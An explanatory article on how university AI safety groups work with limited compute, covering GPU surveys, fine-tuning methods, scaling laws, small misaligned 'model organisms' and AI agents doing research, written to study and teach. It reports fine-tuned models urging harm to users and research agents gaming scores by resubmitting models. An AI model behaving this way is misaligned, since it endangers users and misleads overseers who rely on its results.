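# Academic AI safety research under compute and funding constraints

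## The resources of university groups and of frontier developers

Academic AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Their work includes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models), robustness (how far a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change), interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations) and mathematical theory. The most capable systems they study come from a handful of companies, which own far more computing hardware than any university. Hardware therefore strongly affects which experiments a university group can run for itself and which it can run only on a model made by others.

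A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers using data. The expensive part is pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text or images. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data and costs far less. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Research computing centres allocate time on them in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Researchers call the processing power used to train or run models "compute" and measure it in hours of processor time or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

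Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can get access to a company's model in two main ways. Anyone can download, inspect and alter the parameters of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models. Companies usually keep their other models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets users send inputs and receive outputs without seeing the model's internals.

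### Which research is academic

A professor and a few doctoral students who run their experiments on the university's machines are clearly a university group. Other cases are harder to classify. Some researchers hold a university post and a second job outside it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, for example, lists both the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research organisation Epoch as its first author's affiliations. Universities also host institutes that resemble think tanks more than departments, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

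Studies differ in how they classify papers with both university and company affiliations. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, assigned each paper to the first institution that its senior author listed. Besiroglu and colleagues put collaborations between universities and companies in a separate category. A paper by a doctoral student at a university and a senior author at Google would therefore count as an industry paper in the first study and a collaboration in the second.

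When comparing resources, who owns the hardware matters more than the affiliation listed on the paper. A professor who spends two days a week at a frontier developer may run experiments there that nobody else in the department could repeat. An institute affiliated with a university may have its own donors and rent its own machines. Research should probably count as academic if people employed by or enrolled at a university do it with resources that outsiders to the companies can get, meaning the university's own cluster, grants, public computing, and whatever access companies sell or give away.

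### What researchers say they have

The most detailed figures on academic hardware come from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University. For three weeks in April 2024, they circulated a questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them doctoral students. They were asked what one person could use for one project, which is much less than a department owns. Most could use 1 to 8 GPUs for days at a time. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, and the better-off could use four for weeks.

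About 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. On a five-point scale of satisfaction with their access to GPUs, 66% chose 3 or lower, where 3 meant that they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. One respondent also reported waiting two to three days for an allocation, and 41% worked on clusters that could not link several machines, which limits the size of model that fits. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used them for analysing models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

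Fifty volunteers are a small sample, but the hardware they describe seems typical. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes similar equipment, mainly Nvidia's A100 (a data-centre chip from 2020), with 2 to 8 GPUs per machine at several universities. Resources still varied widely among the volunteers. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected a share of 10,000 newer H100 chips for the country's universities.

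An earlier and larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto et al., 2023), measured that inequality by questioning 312 people in natural language processing (NLP) at universities and companies in July 2021. Of the 229 who gave a number of GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. Together, 87.8% of the 229 had 9.7% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the sample, an average of about five each, while 15 people with more than 100 each had 85.6%. One respondent may have had 3,000, so a single answer considerably affects these shares. Respondents at large companies had more GPUs than academics, but the pairwise differences between job sectors were not statistically significant, and some respondents outside industry also had many GPUs. Of all respondents, 57.4% had been unable in the previous year to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects.

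CSET's survey, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict all this. In mid-2022, CSET contacted AI researchers in the United States, whom it found through papers in 20 leading journals and conferences and, for industry, through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and two thirds of the complete ones came from academia. 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics had spent significantly less money on compute than industry researchers, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the GPU-hours used for their most compute-intensive project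 of the previous five years.

GPU-hours are a poor unit for that comparison because chips differ in speed. Gelles and colleagues partly concede this when they note that academics may use cheaper and slower chips. By the specifications that Khandelwal and colleagues list, an H100 has more than ten times the peak throughput of the RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities, so the same number of GPU-hours can represent a tenfold difference in compute. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware reported in papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. This finding and the GPU-hour comparison can both be true of the same researchers.

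Timing also matters, because CSET sent out its questions before the release of ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. A roboticist's satisfaction with the department's machines in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about whether a student who wanted to study large language models two years later had enough compute. Recruitment probably affects the comparison in the same direction, since a questionnaire about GPUs that spreads through social media is likely to attract people who are short of them.

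Survey answers also depend on what people count as a constraint. Researchers choose projects that fit their hardware and then report, correctly, that hardware did not stop them. One CSET respondent described choosing research areas this way and said they held "several lifetimes worth of projects". In the same survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Heavy users of compute worried most about getting enough, and academics among them worried more than any other group. CSET also reports that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. The surveys therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Lack of compute seldom ends a university career or a project, but it often changes the project, and it most affects people who want to work with large models.

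Newer evidence gives about the same range for academic groups. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on foundation models and combined the answers with data from papers published from 2022 to 2024. Most projects used 1 to 8 GPUs, most commonly 1 to 4, and accepted papers used a median of four. The survey makes these numbers more reliable than figures from papers alone, because only about one paper in six states how many GPUs it used. Where both figures were available, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated.

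The chips themselves have improved, which GPU counts don't reflect. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading NLP conferences. Among papers with usable figures, the median configuration rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak throughput of four A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more. The sample includes company authors, who reported higher capacity, so the academic median is presumably somewhat lower.

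None of these surveys reports on safety researchers as a group. The closest category is "security" in Hao and colleagues' data, which includes adversarial robustness. Papers in that category had a lower median number of GPUs than other papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Applying the general figures to safety groups is an assumption, though a fairly mild one, since these groups work in the same departments as other academic AI groups and wait for time on the same clusters.

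### What an academic budget can train

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it would take to train models on a handful of such GPUs. Their main example is Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters whose original training took 64 GPUs for 3 days, or 192 GPU-days. Few academics could get 64 GPUs for even an hour.

To estimate training time, the team found the largest batch of examples that would fit in memory on each set of GPUs, timed a few training steps on random data, and multiplied up to the 143,000 steps of the original recipe. With default settings, four A100s would need 41 days. The team then applied improvements that have no drawback for the user, such as compiling the code for the particular chip and substituting faster hand-written routines for parts of the network. It then tried up to 22 combinations of methods that save memory: recomputing intermediate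 results instead of storing them, dividing the model's training state among the GPUs, and moving some of it to the computer's main memory. Each of these methods slows the calculation, but the freed memory allows larger batches, and with several GPUs training was often faster overall. The best combination reduced the estimate to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. None of the changes alters the training recipe, so the resulting model should be the same.

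The 18 days look optimistic. The paper puts the total training compute of Pythia-1B at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and the peak speed of an A100 at 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Four A100s that never fell below their theoretical peak would then need

1.9 × 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5 million seconds, or 17.7 days.

Real training runs do not come that close to the limit, and according to the paper, there is extra overhead in practice. A safer estimate is 18 to 41 days, which is still feasible for a group that has a good compute allocation and can wait.

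The same training time can cost very different amounts. The figures below use the hardware prices Khandelwal and colleagues collected in September 2024 and their optimised training times. The price for eight RTX 3090s is the sum of the parts they list.

| Hardware | Purchase price | Days to train Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090 | $4,000 | 109 |
| 8 RTX 3090 | about $21,000 | 30 |
| 2 H100 | $60,000 | 16 |
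| 4 A100 | $85,000 | 18 |
| 4 H100 | $130,000 | 8 |
| 8 A100 | $160,000 | 9 |
| 8 H100 | $250,000 | 4 |

Among data-centre GPUs, two of the newer H100s cost less than four A100s and finished slightly sooner. With the purchase price spread over five years of use, a single training run costs about $800 on A100s and $600 on H100s. Each run therefore costs little, and the obstacles are the upfront purchase price and the weeks during which nobody else can use the machine.

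Renting avoids the upfront expense of buying hardware but costs more in the long run. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, against about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon's cloud service for five years. With the GPUs in constant use, that is roughly $0.57 per GPU-hour for owning and $1.86 for renting. This slightly understates the cost of owning, because the hardware quotes leave out electricity and staff, which the cloud price covers. If a group could rent by the hour at the same rate, owning would be cheaper only if the machine were in use for more than about a third of the time. Shared university clusters are usually busier than that, which helps to explain why so few academics have a cloud budget.

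Training time grows quickly with model size. Pythia-6.9B, which has about seven times as many parameters as Pythia-1B, would take 170 days to train on four A100s and 32 days on eight H100s, and the team tested nothing larger. The amount of training data matters just as much. OLMo-1B, a later open model about the same size as Pythia-1B, was trained on ten times as much text, so training it on four A100s would take about half a year even on the optimistic estimate. Universities can therefore pre-train models, but only ones that are small compared with those that companies release. Much academic safety research avoids pre-training altogether by using methods that need little compute.

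### The scale of frontier developers

Companies rarely publish exact counts of their hardware, so estimates often start from power capacity. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, an investor-run compilation with data to 1 October 2026, has exact GPU counts for national supercomputers but relies on best-available estimates and announced commitments for large companies. Epoch AI converted the total power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. It estimated that Anthropic had far less compute at the end of 2025, though probably still the equivalent of more than one million H100s. The amount available to Google DeepMind and Meta is less clear because their parent companies own about a third of the world's AI compute and divide it among frontier models, cloud customers and other internal uses.

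A fleet of 1.7 million H100s is more than 400,000 times as large as a set of four GPUs. At theoretical peak speed, it could perform the entire training computation of Pythia-1B in about a second and a half. No single experiment gets the whole fleet, because much of it is used to serve customers and a research team inside the company can use only part of the rest. Even a thousandth of the fleet, however, would be 1,700 H100s.

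At the $30,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues quoted for one H100, OpenAI's hardware would cost about $51 billion. This figure gives only the order of magnitude, because OpenAI will not have paid that price for each unit and rents much of its capacity. By comparison, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites an annual survey of American computing departments that grant doctorates, in which a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all research, including salaries. That was up from $28.5 million a year earlier, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles had hardly changed, so the gap between rich and poor departments is growing too. Public computing resources are also small compared with OpenAI's. CSET estimated the first six resources of the main American pilot programme at about 5,000 H100s, or 0.3% of OpenAI's total.

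### The compute divide in published research

To study how the difference in hardware has affected research, Besiroglu and colleagues took some 650 notable machine-learning models and looked at the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only industry authors accounted for 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the decline, since the researchers excluded those that were notable only for wide use, a criterion that favours companies. The decline has continued since. Allen and Taufer report that in 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable models and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

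A second analysis, by Besiroglu and colleagues, covered about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in abstracts to estimate how much compute each subfield used. Where such words became 10% more frequent, the share of papers with only academic authors fell by 1.73%, and in language modelling by 2.76%. The measure is rough, because an abstract can mention billions of parameters even if the authors trained no such model. The share also falls when a professor takes on a company co-author, perhaps only to get access to a bigger cluster. Purely academic teams therefore became rarer where compute mattered most, but academics did not necessarily leave those subjects.

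The paper proposes other causes besides money. Large training runs need engineers who can spread a calculation over thousands of chips and deal with hardware failures, and university groups, which consist mostly of doctoral students, seldom have them. Many academics also prefer questions that a company would not pay for, many of which need little hardware. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes scientists' use of AI, supports the point about engineers. The contribution of industry co-authors remained after controlling for funding and compute, which suggests that they bring know-how, although companies' researchers may also pick the projects that suit them. Industry co-authorship in the study's data roughly halved after 2022. If safety research follows the same pattern, university groups have been losing that know-how while models have become harder to build.

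Research done with less compute has not been proportionally less influential. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported computing capacity each year but received 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citations. Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a safety result may be widely cited even if nobody could test it on a large model. Still, the finding is evidence that a group with four GPUs can contribute.

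Academics responded to the divide largely by studying models that companies had released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers that investigated or built on models of that family in 2019 and 65 in 2021. Meta's Llama models were the most frequently used in the papers from 2022 to 2024 that Hao and colleagues examined. A released model spares a university the cost of pre-training and still lets students examine its internals, modify it and attack it.

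University groups depend on what companies decide to release. Besiroglu and colleagues expect outside scrutiny of the most powerful models to suffer, because companies have commercial reasons to keep both the models and their flaws private. They offer modest evidence of this secrecy. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, about 81% of all-academic teams published their code, compared with an estimated 49% of all-industry teams. They also argue that universities suit this kind of scrutiny, since a tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result about a company's model without risking their job. But when a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the professor can examine it only if the developer grants access.

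## Research methods that need little compute

A group that cannot pre-train a large model can still download one and run it, alter it or compare it with others. The main obstacle is usually memory. GPUs calculate quickly only with data in their own memory, so the model has to fit on the few GPUs the group has.

### Fitting a large model into a few GPUs

Developers usually release parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, so the 70 billion parameters of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B occupy 140 GB. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics and found that their most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB). Just loading the model therefore takes two A100s.

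Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. To store parameters in 4 bits, the software divides them into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. A model with 70 billion parameters then takes up 35 GB, plus a few gigabytes for the scales, and fits on one A6000 GPU, which cost $4,800 in 2024. Rounding slightly changes how the model behaves, so a group that finds a failure in a 4-bit copy should check some of the examples at 16 bits before attributing the failure to the original.

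Training takes far more memory than running. In the usual set-up for full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, the software keeps 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the parameter itself and two hold its gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the model's error. Another four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages that steady the adjustments. For 70 billion parameters, that makes

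70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB.

Fourteen A100s have exactly that much memory, which leaves no room for the calculation's intermediate results. In practice, the group would need two eight-GPU machines with a fast connection between them, which many universities lack.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original parameters frozen and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with

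W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W measures 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B measures 8,192 by 16 and A measures 16 by 8,192, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Their product has the same shape as W, but it can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model.

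Only A and B, together called an adapter, need gradients, precise copies and running averages. If the 0.4% ratio held throughout a 70-billion-parameter model, the adapters would take up about 4 GB during training. The frozen model still takes up 140 GB, which QLoRA reduces by storing each parameter in 4 bits. The software converts each frozen matrix back to 16 bits when it is needed, then discards the converted copy. The adapters stay at higher precision because training makes many small adjustments that 4-bit rounding would erase.

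| Task with a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory, without intermediate results | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running it at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 |
| Running it at 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | more than 14 |
| LoRA at rank 16 | about 144 GB | 2 |
| QLoRA at rank 16 | about 39 GB | 1 |

LoRA saves much less time than memory, since every training example still has to pass through the whole model. But fine-tuning runs are often short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, fine-tuned each of their models on 5,400 examples in 43 steps, using rank-32 adapters. Their largest model had 671 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as the models a university can comfortably pre-train.

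### Predicting from models that already exist

Some questions concern models that a group can't run at all, or that nobody has built yet. The standard tool for these is a scaling law, a curve fitted to the way a model's error falls as training compute rises. Within one family of models (the same recipe at several sizes), the relation is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(error) ≈ β × log(compute) + α.

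A developer finds α and β by training models of many sizes with the same recipe. Universities cannot afford that, and public model families usually have only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit. Each family also has its own α and β, so researchers cannot simply pool the families.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool them without training any models. They assume that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's performance on every task, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. If S is the list of a model's capabilities, b its error on a standard benchmark and E its error on the task of interest, then

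b ≈ γ · S,

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν,

logit(E) ≈ β · S + α.

θ and ν differ between model families, while α, β and γ are the same for all models. The logit, ln(E / (1 − E)), turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line, which suits tasks where models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

To use the method, a group collects published benchmark scores for many models. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models, and these sums serve as S. The group tests the weaker models on the task of interest, fits the last equation, and inserts the S of a stronger model to predict how that model will do. The group doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train the stronger model, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developer keeps that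 figure secret.

Ruan and colleagues checked the assumption on 77 models from 21 families, using benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they then predicted abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly in large models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that require many steps and the use of tools, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They estimated that a later study would need to test only 10 to 20 models.

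In safety research, observational scaling laws should be better at predicting models' capabilities than their tendencies, because they assume that capabilities determine the outcome. That assumption seems reasonable for dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software. It is less reasonable for whether a model deceives its users, which also depends on how its developer fine-tuned it. Two equally capable models may have had very different fine-tuning.

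A related approach has worked for probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples for each. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one. Scaling laws fitted to a family's smallest models predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These predictions are useful for planning, but they extend only one model size up.

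### Small models trained to show a failure

Biologists study diseases in model organisms such as mice and flies because experiments on them are cheap and repeatable. Safety researchers use the same term for a small model that they deliberately train to show a failure. The best-studied of these failures is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes said that humanity should be eradicated or told users to electrocute themselves.

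In 2025, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models, down to about half a billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1 GB, and even full fine-tuning needs only about 8 GB, so a student can run the experiment on a desktop GPU. The training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They also showed that a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, such an adapter has only 16,384 parameters.

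In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the design on a 14-billion-parameter model. They asked the fine-tuned model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a rule that excludes most gibberish. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, with 168 prompts outside the training subject and eight answers to each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for medical fine-tuning, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports.

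Experiments that need little compute are also easier to check, and such checks have qualified several early claims. Rao and colleagues alternated bad and good financial advice and at first found that about 40 good examples restored the model's behaviour. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. The abrupt changes inside the adapter that Turner and colleagues had linked to misalignment also did not consistently correspond to the behaviour.

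Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how far findings carry over between training sets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. For each training set, they also found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The directions from medical and financial fine-tuning were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it give more misaligned answers. An explanation based on one model organism may therefore fail on another that shows the same behaviour, even if the two are the same size.

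### From small models to large ones

Several safety findings have held when researchers moved to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For all ten failures, the improvement persisted when they applied the chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

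*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should be required to release small "analog" versions of their models, gives further examples. In one, researchers took seven directions that steer the behaviour of Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters and transferred them to an 8-billion-parameter model, where they had the same effects as directions found in that model itself. The paper calls such transfer reliable, but its examples are too limited to support this. They cover size increases of roughly two to eight times, mostly within one model family, and the authors were arguing for a policy that reliable transfer would support.

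The evidence on emergent misalignment is much less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They ran every comparison twice with different random seeds (the starting values for random choices in training). Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Across these models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to show a stronger effect (r = 0.67).

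*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened after fine-tuning. The team at ETH Zürich fine-tuned eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Their summary score is the average share of the possible worsening that occurred. A 14-billion-parameter model had the worst score, 0.565, compared with 0.306 for the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.217 for one with 4 billion parameters and 0.079 for one with 31 billion.

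Differences in model size and training data help reconcile these results. The ETH team tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so it could not have seen a threshold near 200 billion. Most of its datasets also contained something other than insecure code, which is a weak trigger for emergent misalignment. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, the insecure-code models in the ETH study had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, though a finer test detected more discrimination. A student who tried only insecure code on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that emergent misalignment does not occur at that size, but could well have found it by using bad medical advice instead.

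Extrapolation can even get the direction wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). The trend was not statistically significant, but anyone who extended it would have expected very large models to be the safest. Outside safety research, *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) used small models to judge training data for larger ones and found that the smaller models gave much noisier results and sometimes favoured the wrong data.

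Methods that need little compute can also produce false negatives. In the ETH study, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, with a score of 0.001. It may be unusually resistant, or LoRA may have had too little influence on it, because the adapters did not touch the mechanism that 48 of its 64 layers use to combine information from different words. Full fine-tuning could help determine which explanation is right, but it would take several times the memory. The team also trained each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset only once, because repeating them would have taken substantially more GPU time. The study's error margins therefore leave out the variation between training runs, which was large enough in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment to change the conclusion about three models.

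A positive result in a small model is good evidence that a certain kind of training can cause a certain failure. It also gives other groups a system for testing explanations and remedies with little compute. It provides little evidence about how often the failure would occur in a model a hundred times as large. A negative result supports even fewer conclusions, and authors should probably limit it to the sizes, data and training method they used. Testing at several sizes helps, especially if the group reserves the largest model its hardware can hold, perhaps a quantised one, for a final check. If a remedy works on small models, that is a reason to try it on larger ones, but the group then depends on the interest of others with more hardware.

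### AI agents as research labour

The methods above save compute, but people still have to think of experiments and run them. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through long tasks without supervision, could now do part of that work. Such agents produced the training methods that Chen and colleagues tested at larger scale. The study is a collaboration between Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

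For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use benchmark data, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For every failure, the model trained with the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

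Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

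An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about 75 GPU-hours, which is less than a day on four GPUs, though scoring adds to that. A university group could afford to run such a search.

The approach requires a failure that benchmarks can measure. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so someone had to assemble three to five good benchmarks for each failure. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Better monitoring may catch such cheating, but unintentional errors could be harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much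 alignment research has no clear measure of success, so automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without a fixed score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting changes in a model's input data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for API use and additional GPU time to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

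The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Their judgment was much worse than their engineering. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but discarded them after small and unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the experimental design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar flaws, but it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days.

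Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the two studies are reasonably consistent. Agents can search through many variations when they have a score to compare them by, but they do poorly when they have to decide what would count as an answer.

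Doctoral students spend much of their time searching through variations, and universities have plenty of students. A department can assign a student to a problem for a year and spend very little on computing. If agents do the same work, the department has to pay for inference, and most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget even for renting GPUs. One search costs little, but running five agents for a year at $4 an hour each would cost about $175,000, roughly twice the price of a machine with four A100s. Frontier developers run the models on their own hardware and can afford many such searches at once.

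Researchers can also choose better targets for the agents. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. No university could have run this experiment alone, because the early version was available only inside Anthropic.

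Agents could still help with universities' greatest weakness, a shortage of professional engineers, because engineering is what the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did best. A student with good judgment and a modest API budget might be able to run experiments that used to require a team. How much agents can help depends on which models developers are willing to sell for this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

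## Building and running benchmarks

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could search for remedies only because several benchmarks already existed for each failure. University groups build many of the benchmarks that safety researchers use. Most of the work is deciding what to measure and writing good tasks, which takes a lot of expert time but hardly any compute. Compute starts to matter when a group runs the finished benchmark, especially on the newest models.

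### From a property to a score

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six major conferences. The review divides a benchmark into the phenomenon its creators want to measure, the task they give the model, the metric that scores the model's answers, and the claim they base on the score. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

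Defining the phenomenon a benchmark measures needs no hardware, but authors often do it poorly. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions open to dispute. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because researchers disagree on what words like "harmlessness" cover.

Two university teams largely avoided it by choosing properties narrow enough for a program to check. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, tests how well AI agents find and exploit security flaws. It uses 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string called a flag. In one challenge, a file on the server gives away the username and password, and a programming error lets the attacker skip the one-time code.

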